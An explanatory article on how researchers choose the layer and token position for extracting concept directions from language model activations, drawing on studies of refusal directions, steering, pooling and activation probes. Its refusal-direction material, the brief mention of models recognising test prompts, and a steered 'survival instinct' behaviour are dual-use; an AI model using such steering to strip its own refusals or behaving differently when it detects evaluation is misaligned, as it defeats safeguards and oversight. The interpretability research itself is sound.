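# Choosing the layer and token position when extracting directions from a language model's activations

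## How a direction is read from a model's hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Many concepts that researchers care about, such as truth, sentiment or the refusal of a harmful request, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, so that moving along a direction means more of the concept. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers can use such a direction to monitor the model, by measuring how far the numbers lie along it, or to steer the model, by pushing the numbers along it to change what the model writes.

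A language model produces a separate list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer, easily thousands for a short prompt. Researchers must choose which layer and token position to extract a direction from, and a different choice may give a different direction. This can change what the direction measures and how well it works, though papers often cover the choice in only a line or two of an appendix.

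### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted sum of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

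Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector that results the residual stream. For one token passing through one layer:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

In the models that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes, the MLP takes its input after attention in the same layer has added its output, so it can compute something new from information that attention has just brought in. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before attention and the MLP each use it. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out, reasoning that the neighbouring weights can absorb it, up to a variable scaling.

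Because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, the vector at any layer is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of the attention part) remove earlier layers' output in this way.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, according to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) gives a range across models of 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more. It also notes that early layers tend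 to capture low-level features, while middle and late layers capture more abstract ones.

Papers number layers differently, so their layer numbers can't always be compared directly. Arditi and colleagues take a layer's activation at its start, while *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how soon reasoning models settle on an action, takes it at the end. The vector at the end of layer 13 is also the vector at the start of layer 14, so it is numbered 14 under the first convention and 13 under the second.

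Attention in most language models is causal, meaning that a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can therefore reflect the whole text. Two texts that begin with the same tokens also have identical activations at every position before the first token that differs.

### From two sets of texts to one direction

The commonest way to get a direction is difference-in-means. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at the same layer and token each time. Then:

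direction = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

Arditi and colleagues, for instance, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two means.

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, and Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rely on this when they build matched pairs. Any other average difference between the sets, such as topic, length or tone, remains. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, therefore average over many diverse prompts to average out what is specific to particular ones. They also cite a theoretical result by Nora Belrose that supports the method. If a linear rule can detect a concept, any direction that predicts it must have some alignment with the difference-in-means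 vector, and among interventions that add one fixed vector, moving along difference-in-means has the largest guaranteed effect.

Researchers can also get a direction from a probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines probes as small classifiers trained on a larger model's frozen activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the products into a score. Logistic regression, the usual training method, picks the weights that best separate the two classes. The direction is the vector of these weights, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* uses probe weights to steer between emotions. A difference-in-means vector can also serve as a probe if each activation is scored by its projection onto the vector.

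The two methods can give different directions even at the same layer and token, because difference-in-means uses only the two class averages, while logistic regression also depends on how the activations scatter around them. Logistic regression may therefore give little weight to a coordinate that differs strongly between the classes but is noisy. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

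Steering puts the direction back into the model as it runs:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) gives the standard form for steering, in which a positive strength α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. Because vectors differ in length, the same α can push the model much further with one vector than with another. To correct for this, Bajwa and Poesio scale every direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average activation with it.

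Where to add the vector is a separate choice from where to read it. Akar describes two well-known methods that add it at different positions. Activation Addition takes the difference between a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition reads the last token of each example, averages the differences over many pairs, and adds the resulting vector at every position as the model generates text, which may be hundreds of tokens.

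Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, summing the products, and dividing by both lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated (perpendicular) ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions extracted from a model is therefore well above what chance would produce, though most of each vector is still perpendicular to the other.

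Sweeps and activation patching can also help researchers choose a layer and token position. In a sweep, they extract and test a direction at every candidate layer or token. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the output, which they can do before they have a direction.

### The usual extraction sites

An extraction site is a layer together with a token position or a span of tokens. A model's layers are fixed in number and order, but token positions are harder to match across texts, which differ in length and wording. Most of the common sites are therefore defined so that they pick out the same place in every text.

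Chat models wrap a conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of extra tokens. A marker opens the user's turn, the user's text follows, another marker closes the turn, and a header introduces the assistant's turn. The template tokens between the user's last word and the model's first are called the post-instruction tokens. Llama 3 has five: the end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. Arditi and colleagues extract candidate directions from all the post-instruction tokens.

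The last content token, the final token of the user's own text, comes just before the post-instruction tokens. It follows the rest of the request, but it is a different word or punctuation mark from one prompt to the next. The post-instruction tokens avoid that variation. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) chooses template tokens for a related reason, because a fixed position can fall in different parts of the content depending on the prompt's length.

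The last post-instruction token is the prompt-end position, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. This position is useful for studying what the model is going to do. *Therefore I am. I Think* takes a mean-difference vector there, before the model has generated any reasoning, and uses it as a proxy for the model's inclination to call an external tool.

The last token of the prompt is a common default position for reading a direction, but it can fail. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates test prompts from prompts in real use. It builds its probes from 16 pairs of prompts and reads activations at the last token after the chat template is applied. In five of six models, the separation peaked at middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it appeared only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so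 the study also reports results for that model using an average over all the prompt's tokens.

Two papers can use "last token" for positions with quite different surrounding text, because chat templates end differently. Alibaba's Qwen3 template, for example, places an empty reasoning block after the assistant's header. Akar reads the fifth token from the end for Qwen3 but the last token for several other models.

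Activations can also be read from the model's answer. The response average is the mean activation over all the answer's tokens, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls difference-in-means on such averages the standard recipe. Han and colleagues average within each response before averaging across responses, so long and short answers count equally. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the approach to 240 character traits. For each trait, some system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) encourage it and others discourage it. A scoring system rates how strongly the answers show the trait, and the trait vector is the difference between the two mean response activations.

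A direction computed from activations averaged over the response may partly reflect vocabulary, such as the words typical of a dramatic answer. The answers in the two classes contain different words, and the averages include the embeddings of those words and whatever the layers compute from them. Directions read from prompt tokens largely avoid this. Whether the influence of vocabulary is a fault depends on the use, since a monitor meant to detect a dramatic tone can reasonably use vocabulary as evidence.

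Sometimes the hidden state is read only at the exact-answer token. This is the token that states the choice, such as the letter in a multiple-choice reply, or one directly attached to it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adopted this approach because fixed positions often landed on padding or the end-of-sequence token, which contain no answer. It uses the closing parenthesis of the selected option instead, and adjusts the token index for each model.

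Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have more token positions from which to read a direction. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) extracts vectors from the first reasoning token, the last reasoning token, and the mean over all reasoning tokens, at each of 62 layers.

### Pooling many tokens into one

A model produces one activation per token, but a probe needs one vector or one score for the whole text. Pooling is the rule for reducing the per-token activations to that single vector or score.

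- Last-token pooling keeps the activation of the final token in the span and drops the rest.
- Mean pooling averages over all the tokens, each with the same weight.
- Maximum pooling keeps the highest value found anywhere in the span.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns during training.

Last-token pooling relies on the model having gathered the relevant information at the last token. An activation contains context from earlier tokens, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* points out that this context is compressed and filtered, so pooling across tokens can recover signal that no single position retains. Hazenoot and colleagues explain that mean pooling dilutes a signal that is active in only a few tokens, while maximum pooling brings out such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers.

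"Maximum" has two meanings in this literature. Hazenoot and colleagues take the highest value across tokens for each number in the activation separately, which can produce a vector that no single token had. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which trains probes to flag conversations where much is at stake, scores every token with the probe and takes the maximum score. With a linear probe, this distinction doesn't matter for the mean, because the average of the tokens' scores equals the score of their average activation.

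In attention pooling, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned query vector to get a relevance number, uses a softmax function to turn these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and scores the weighted average of the activations with a second learned vector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that attention probes raised too many alarms on long inputs, and proposes keeping only the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's attention heads. It also describes a variant that computes attention-weighted averages inside sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the largest. Both aim to keep a short harmful passage detectable within a long harmless text.

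### Why two sites give two directions

The residual-stream rule shows how directions from different sites are related. Difference-in-means is linear: the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Applying it to both sides of the update rule gives, for any one token position,

direction at a later layer = direction at an earlier layer + mean difference in everything the layers between have added

This holds however complicated the calculations inside attention and the MLP are, since it concerns only their outputs. The direction at layer 20 is the direction at layer 10 plus the differences added by the ten layers in between. The two directions nearly coincide if those differences are small or point along the old direction, but not if they are large and point elsewhere. The same identity doesn't hold for logistic regression, because its weights depend on scatter as well as on averages.

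A template token has the same embedding in both classes, so the difference between the classes starts at zero there (leaving aside older designs that also add a position vector at the input). The MLP processes each token separately and gives the same output for the same input, so the first difference must arrive through attention, from tokens that differ between the classes. After that, the MLP receives different inputs in the two classes and can add differences of its own. Any direction found at a template token therefore consists of what attention carried in and what later parts of the model computed from it.

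Ordinary words, like template tokens, can be identical in both prompts of a pair. For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio pair a system prompt describing an honest assistant with one describing a deceptive assistant, then follow both with the same true statement, cut off five words before its end. In one example, the probe uses only the activations for "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which is seven of the 56 tokens. Those seven tokens are the same in both prompts, so any difference in their activations comes from the system prompt through attention. If the probe also used the system prompt's activations, it could tell the two prompts apart by detecting the word "deceptive".

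The directions read at two token positions can differ greatly, even when one position gets its signal from the other. Suppose activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and the mean difference between the classes at the last content token is (2, 0, 0). A later template token starts with a difference of (0, 0, 0). Attention then copies part of the content token's difference to the template token, adding (1, 0, 0). The two directions now have a cosine similarity of 1, because the vectors differ only in length. A later MLP responds to the copied signal by adding (0, 3, 0), so the template token's difference becomes (1, 3, 0) and its cosine similarity with the content token's difference drops to 0.32. The copied signal is still present in the first number, but the MLP's contribution is three times as large.

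The same step that makes directions differ between tokens can also make them differ between layers at a single token. The template token's direction is (1, 0, 0) before the MLP and (1, 3, 0) after it, and the cosine between the two is again 0.32.

Averaging the final differences at the two tokens gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the content token's direction and 0.89 with the template token's. The average is closer to the template token's direction because that token's difference vector is longer (about 3.2, compared with 2). Mean pooling weights every token equally, but tokens where the classes are farther apart still influence the direction more.

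Suppose the span also includes eight tokens with no difference between the classes. The average difference over all ten tokens is then (0.3, 0.3, 0), which points the same way as before but is a fifth as long. The signal in each text's average therefore shrinks, and independent noise in the tokens does not shrink as fast. Bajwa and Poesio found this kind of dilution in data for a high-stakes probe, where template tokens made up 53% of a training row. They removed these tokens because, they say, the tokens are identical across the classes. But identical tokens can still have different activations if they come after the text that differs, and studies that read post-instruction tokens depend on this. In a causal model, template tokens that come before the user's text cannot hold any difference that the text creates. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* can consider tokens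 on both sides of the prompt because its models fill in masked words using attention in both directions.

When the two texts in a pair differ only in their last token, mean pooling changes the length of the difference vector but not its direction. Causal attention makes the activations at all earlier tokens equal, so they cancel, and the mean-pooled difference is the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 true-or-false items and found an average cosine of 0.99999 between the two differences. The division still changed some of the probe's verdicts, because it shrank the signal more in longer claims and a probe compares the signal's size with a threshold. One probe labelled 66% of the claims true with the scaling and 55% after the researchers removed it.

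In the worked example, the (0, 3, 0) from the MLP might be a clearer version of the same concept, a different concept that the model derives from it, or one share of a signal that other tokens also carry. We can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. Researchers take three views. The first treats layer and token as settings to tune. Each choice gives a better or worse estimate of a single direction, and researchers test which to keep, as Arditi and colleagues did when searching for a refusal direction. The second view is that the concept being measured depends on the layer and token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last content token group prompts by harmfulness, while those at the prompt-end position group them by whether the model refuses. The third view is that the signal is spread out and should be pooled.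 This fits the finding of Han and colleagues that vectors averaged over whole responses steered more strongly than vectors from five-token spans.

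## The view that layer and token are settings to tune for one direction

If a concept such as refusal has one direction in a given model, extraction sites differ only in how well they estimate it. In an early layer the model may not yet have worked out whether a request is harmful, and at some tokens attention may have brought in very little of what it has worked out. For any one site:

measured direction = strength of the concept there × true direction + error

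The strength and the error change from site to site, but the true direction stays the same. If that is right, nobody needs a theory of which site is correct, because a search will find a good one.

### The search for a refusal direction

The best-known example is the search for a refusal direction, first described in the post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024). In that post, the team varied only the layer. They computed one difference-in-means vector per layer from activations at the last token of the prompt, then kept the vector that worked best on a validation set. According to a footnote, other tokens at the end of the instruction gave better results in some models.

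In the paper that followed, Arditi and colleagues also searched over tokens. They computed a candidate direction for each combination of layer and post-instruction token in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 candidates, and Llama-3 70B has 400. They scored each candidate by its effect on refusal and on the model's ordinary output, and kept one per model. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

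| Model | Token, counted from the end | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | last | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | last | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | last | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | last | 62 of 80 | 78% |
| Yi 6B | fifth | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Yi 34B | last | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Gemma 2B | second | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | last | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | last | 14 of 32 | 44% |
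| Llama-2 13B | last | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Llama-2 70B | last | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | fifth | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Llama-3 70B | fifth | 25 of 80 | 31% |

The search selected the last token in nine models, the fifth from last in three and the second from last in one. The selected layers range from 26% to 78% of the way through the model. The settings differ even within a model family. The two Yi models share a chat template, but the search selected the fifth token from the end in one and the last in the other. The three Llama-2 models have the same selected token, but their layers are at 44%, 65% and 26% of the depth.

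These results are consistent with the tuning view, since the best value of a setting often changes from one network to the next, but they also fit another explanation. In Llama 3, the fifth token from the end is the end-of-turn marker, right after the user's text, while the last token is the prompt-end position. If harmfulness and refusal show up at different tokens, as Zhao and colleagues report, the selected position could vary between models because the search sometimes finds one concept and sometimes the other.

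Arditi and colleagues also excluded the last fifth of the layers from the search. A model chooses its next token by comparing the final activation with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot" or the "As" of "As an AI". A direction from the last layers may lie close to the output vectors of those tokens. It could change the refusal rate by making the word "I" more or less likely, without affecting whatever led the model to refuse. The limit may have mattered for Qwen 72B, where they selected layer 62 and the last layer allowed was 63.

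This is a sensible precaution. It also means the team believes that a candidate can score well for the wrong reason and that the score alone isn't enough to detect this.

The post gives a further reason to think of refusal as one direction. In the middle and late layers, the first principal component of the last-token activations (the direction along which they vary most) was enough to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and beyond a certain layer it coincided with the difference-in-means vector. So within each of those layers, a single direction accounts for most of the difference between the two sets of prompts, though that direction could change from layer to layer.

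### A best layer shared by many behaviours

Sweeps over many behaviours give the view broader support. If the best layer is a setting of the model and doesn't depend on the concept, directions for different concepts should work best at about the same layer.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, found that seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, responded most to steering at similar layers. Each example was a multiple-choice question ending in the letter A or B, with one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The researchers read activations at the letter, then steered at each layer in turn with strengths of −1 and +1. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, all seven behaviours responded most at or next to layer 13. In the 13-billion-parameter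 model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, repeated the exercise with a much wider set of 40 datasets, most of them about personas (religious, political or moral views, for example) and risky AI behaviour. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that fits the behaviour, and used the slope of a straight line fitted to the results as their measure of steerability. The best layer was much the same across many datasets, although they had expected steering to work best at the layer whose level of abstraction matched the concept. They fixed the layer at 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Layer 30 did best on many datasets in Llama-2-70B, and layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B.

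Steering worked badly on some of the datasets, so Tan and colleagues swept the layers again for the worst ones to check whether they needed a different layer. For almost all of them, the best layer stayed the same. A year later, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reported similar sweeps on Llama 3, with the best results at layer 15 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model.

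There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, using the same strengths at every layer may not give a fair comparison, because activations grow longer as they pass through a model, and so do the vectors extracted from them, though not necessarily at the same rate. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that each layer might have its own best strength and that their choice could have skewed the result. Second, the datasets have a lot in common besides the model. Every question is answered with A or B, the vector comes from the token of that letter, and the score is the model's preference between the letters. The shared layer may reflect how these models answer multiple-choice questions as much as it reflects the concepts.

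Later work has found a shared region more often than a single shared layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested the same seven behaviours on four models. Raj scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then searched the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2. This compares nearby layers at their own best strengths, but the initial scan would still miss a distant layer that needs a larger strength.

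In Llama 2 7B, layer 13 was best for five behaviours, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 11 for survival instinct (a preference for staying in operation). In Mistral 7B, layer 13 was best for six behaviours and layer 15 for one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers ranged from 12 to 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28 layers, they ranged from 17 to 19, clearly deeper than in the other three models. Raj concludes that researchers should choose the layer separately for each behaviour, but once they know the model, they have only a narrow range of layers to choose from.

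Raj's search and Arditi and colleagues' search found the same layer for refusal in Llama 2 7B. Raj reports it as 13 and Arditi and colleagues as 14, because Raj numbers points in the residual stream by the end of a layer and they number them by the start. The two searches used different prompts, tokens and scores, so their agreement is what the tuning view predicts, though it could be luck. Once the numbering is aligned, the searches differ by two layers for Llama 3 8B and its successor Llama 3.1 8B.

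The best layers vary more in other set-ups. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which steers with a different kind of vector, reports best layers from 10 to 20 across four tasks in one Llama model. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that using a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when another layer would work well.

The layer that is best on average may not be best for each question. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) searched for the best layer for each input separately, using Tan and colleagues' two main models and 13 of their datasets. On average, this layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed layer in Llama-2-7B and 6.5 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Steering each input at its own best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Some of that gain comes from the selection, because picking the best of 32 or 40 layers for every question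 would raise measured steerability even if the layers differed only by chance. But a small network that Gadgil and colleagues trained to predict the layer from the prompt also beat the fixed layer on new questions, so part of the variation must be systematic.

The sweeps therefore suggest that, within one model and one format, a researcher who has found a good layer for one behaviour can start near it for the next. They are weaker evidence about whether a concept has one direction, because a model could have a stretch of layers where it is easy to push in any direction. All concepts would then share a best layer, even if their directions changed a lot from one layer to the next.

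### Moving a direction to another layer, or reading it from other tokens

A more direct test is to extract a direction at one layer and use it at another. Panickssery and colleagues did this with their layer-13 vectors in Llama 2 7B. The vectors still worked at other layers, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13. The researchers conclude that the direction represents the behaviour generally and isn't specific to one layer. This is the strongest evidence among these results for a single direction.

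The result for earlier layers is weaker evidence than it seems, however. A vector added at layer 9 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 13, along with anything the layers in between have computed from it. Adding the vector at layer 9 could therefore work even if the model's own direction for sycophancy at that layer were quite different.

Later layers are a cleaner test, and the effect drops steeply there around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the information by then. Activations are also longer in later layers, so the same vector changes them proportionally less, which may contribute to the drop. The vector still transfers well to the few layers just after 13. Panickssery and colleagues also found that vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, and that the similarity fades with distance, more slowly in the second half of the model.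 This fits a direction that settles at some point, but not one that is the same in every layer.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two token choices, and the comparison can be used to support the view that token position is a setting to tune. A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the activation, preserving the directions in which activations from a concept's example sentences are large and shrinking the others. The researchers built conceptors from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, using either the mean activation over each sentence's tokens or the last token's activation alone. They measured the win ratio, the share of test prompts on which the steered answer scored higher for the concept than the unsteered one.

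Whether the activations came from mean pooling or the last token made almost no difference. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the best win ratio was 0.82 with mean pooling and 0.80 with the last token. For political leaning, the ratios were 0.72 and 0.74. The median over all the settings tested was the same for both sources, 0.48 for sentiment and 0.46 for political leaning. The p-value was 0.58, so if the source had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear 58% of the time.

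A high p-value does not show that there is no difference. The median win ratios are also below 0.5, which means that steering raised the score on fewer than half the prompts. The typical setting therefore hardly worked, and two sources will look alike when neither has much effect. The best settings did work, and their results are also close, but each is a single maximum over many trials.

The study is also weak evidence for the view. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compare steering results but don't report the angle between what the two sources yield. They also argue that concepts fill many dimensions and that sentiment and political leaning are richest at different depths. Their result helps in choosing between the two sources for a conceptor, but it can't show that the sources contain the same direction.

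### Whether the losing candidates are copies of the winner

In all these searches, a direction is selected because adding or removing it changes the model's behavior. The tuning view also requires the rejected candidates to be poorer estimates of the same direction. But a candidate can score low for other reasons, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The candidate may represent a different concept that happens to differ between the two sets of prompts, such as danger or an unusual topic. Or it may be an accurate direction at a layer and token position where the rest of the model makes little use of it.

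*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* makes no claim about what the directions represent. The name "refusal direction" is for convenience, and the vectors might represent harm or danger, or nothing that people could interpret.

Two candidates that do equally well aren't necessarily estimates of the same direction, since quite different vectors can have the same effect. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, extracted directions from harmful and harmless prompts with several methods, including principal components and the usual difference between averages. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough and adding more brought little improvement, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. But several distinct directions gave about the same control, so more than one direction can be enough on its own.

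In the same study, Wang and colleagues also looked at refusal in general contexts, where the model is instructed to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Even five directions together did not capture this behaviour. However, they took the directions for harmful requests from the last token of a prompt and those for general refusal from the last token of a finished response, so the comparison varies the token position as well as the kind of refusal.

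*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, some for safety and others because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, but steering with any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

There is a general reason why this can happen. For a small push, the effect of steering is roughly linear:

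change in output scores ≈ α × J × v

Here α is the strength, v is the steering vector, and J is a matrix showing how much each output score changes with each number in the activation. If another vector, w, has no effect on the output scores, so that J × w = 0, then v and v + w have the same effect, although they may point in very different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that behaviour alone can't identify a steering vector. The equation is an approximation, and there may be no vector that has zero effect on every prompt, but one with very little effect would cause almost the same problem.

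Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They extracted vectors for five traits in two models, using both difference-in-means and principal components. The cosine similarity between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that barely steer would also show such a small difference. The pair at −0.54, for sentiment in a Llama model, point in partly opposite directions, so if they have the same effect on sentiment, that effect may be small.

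Researchers could test the idea of noisy copies more directly. Difference-in-means averages over examples, so using four times as many prompts halves its random error. If two sites differ only through such error, the cosine similarity between their directions should rise to nearly 1 as researchers add prompts. Researchers could also split the prompts in half and compute a direction from each half at each site. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.98, for example, but those from the two sites have a similarity of only 0.5, random error can't explain the difference between the sites.

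A search that keeps only the best candidate never makes this comparison. However, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* mentions that fewer prompts also gave good results, which suggests that sampling noise was low at the selected site. If it was equally low at the other sites, something other than sampling noise must explain the differences between candidates.

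## The view that the token position decides which concept is found

If sampling noise doesn't explain why two sites give different directions, the directions may represent different concepts. In the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts, chat models refuse most of the harmful prompts and answer most of the harmless ones, so a vector that separates the two sets could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which. Zhao and colleagues argue that the vector mostly represents harmfulness at the last content token and mostly represents refusal at the prompt-end position.

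Removing the post-instruction tokens from the chat template made chat models refuse far fewer of the same harmful requests. This suggests that the refusal forms at these template tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

The observation is weak evidence on its own, because a prompt without its template is unlike the chats the model was trained on. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports the same drop in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and attributes it to the unfamiliar format. Yeo and colleagues also analyzed the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few active at a time. The features that drive refusal were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, which supports Zhao and colleagues more directly.

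### Requests that separate harmfulness from refusal

To separate the two concepts, Zhao and colleagues needed requests where the model does the wrong thing. They collected four groups of plainly worded instructions: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The first two groups defined two clusters of activations. The researchers then scored the mismatched groups by which cluster they were closer to:

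score = similarity to the refused harmful cluster − similarity to the accepted harmless cluster

If activations at a token reflect harmfulness, a harmful request that the model accepted should have a high score. If they reflect refusal, it should have a low one. The results reversed between the two positions:

| Group | Closer cluster at the last content token | Closer cluster at the prompt-end position |
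|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

This result is hard to reconcile with the tuning view. A noisier copy of the harmfulness direction at the prompt-end position would make the groups overlap, but it wouldn't make them switch clusters. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result well either. Models often refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. If activations at the last content token reflected only such words, these requests should fall in the harmful cluster there.

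Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the counterargument that the model may accept some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless. Activations at the prompt-end position would then still cluster by harmfulness, but according to the model's incorrect classification. The result at the last content token counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because the model seems to have classified the same requests correctly a few tokens earlier. But its classification could have changed between the two positions, so clustering can't settle the question.

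They also checked the neighbouring positions, averaging over the middle layers. The last content token was the only position where, in every model, both mismatched groups fell on the side that harmfulness predicts. The tokens before it come too early to reflect the whole request, but that doesn't explain why the template tokens after it failed the test. Arditi and colleagues searched only post-instruction tokens, so they didn't try the last content token.

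The last content token varies between prompts, so a direction read there can also reflect how the prompts end. Llorente-Saguer points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) that every prompt in AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, ends in a full stop, while almost none do in Alpaca, a common harmless set. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation mark separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. A difference-in-means vector read at the last token of these prompts would largely capture the difference between full stops and words, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt before extracting any directions.

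### The reply-inversion test

Steering can show whether a direction affects the model's judgement, which a direction that reflects only punctuation should not do. But ordinary steering can't distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two should push the model toward opposite answers.

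The prompt states what the user wants to do and asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so the correct answer resembles agreement for a harmful request and refusal for a harmless one. The researchers then steer the model and see whether the answer changes.

| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
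|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

For the cake request, adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as it should if the model now treats the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No", but this is weak evidence by itself because a vector with no effect would do the same. The bomb request is more informative because adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness would reinforce "Certainly", while one that makes refusal words more likely would be expected to produce "No". The two directions also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

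A reader of the team's online write-up objected to the word "refusal". The "refusal rate" in this test is the share of "No" answers, but a model that answers "No" has answered the question instead of declining to answer. The reader suggested that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal at all.

The authors confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They said the direction is named for its effect, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal in the context, and that this may be shallower than true refusal. They considered it an open question whether models represent declining to answer as a concept or only learn to produce refusal words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The authors expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes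 still answer something like "No".

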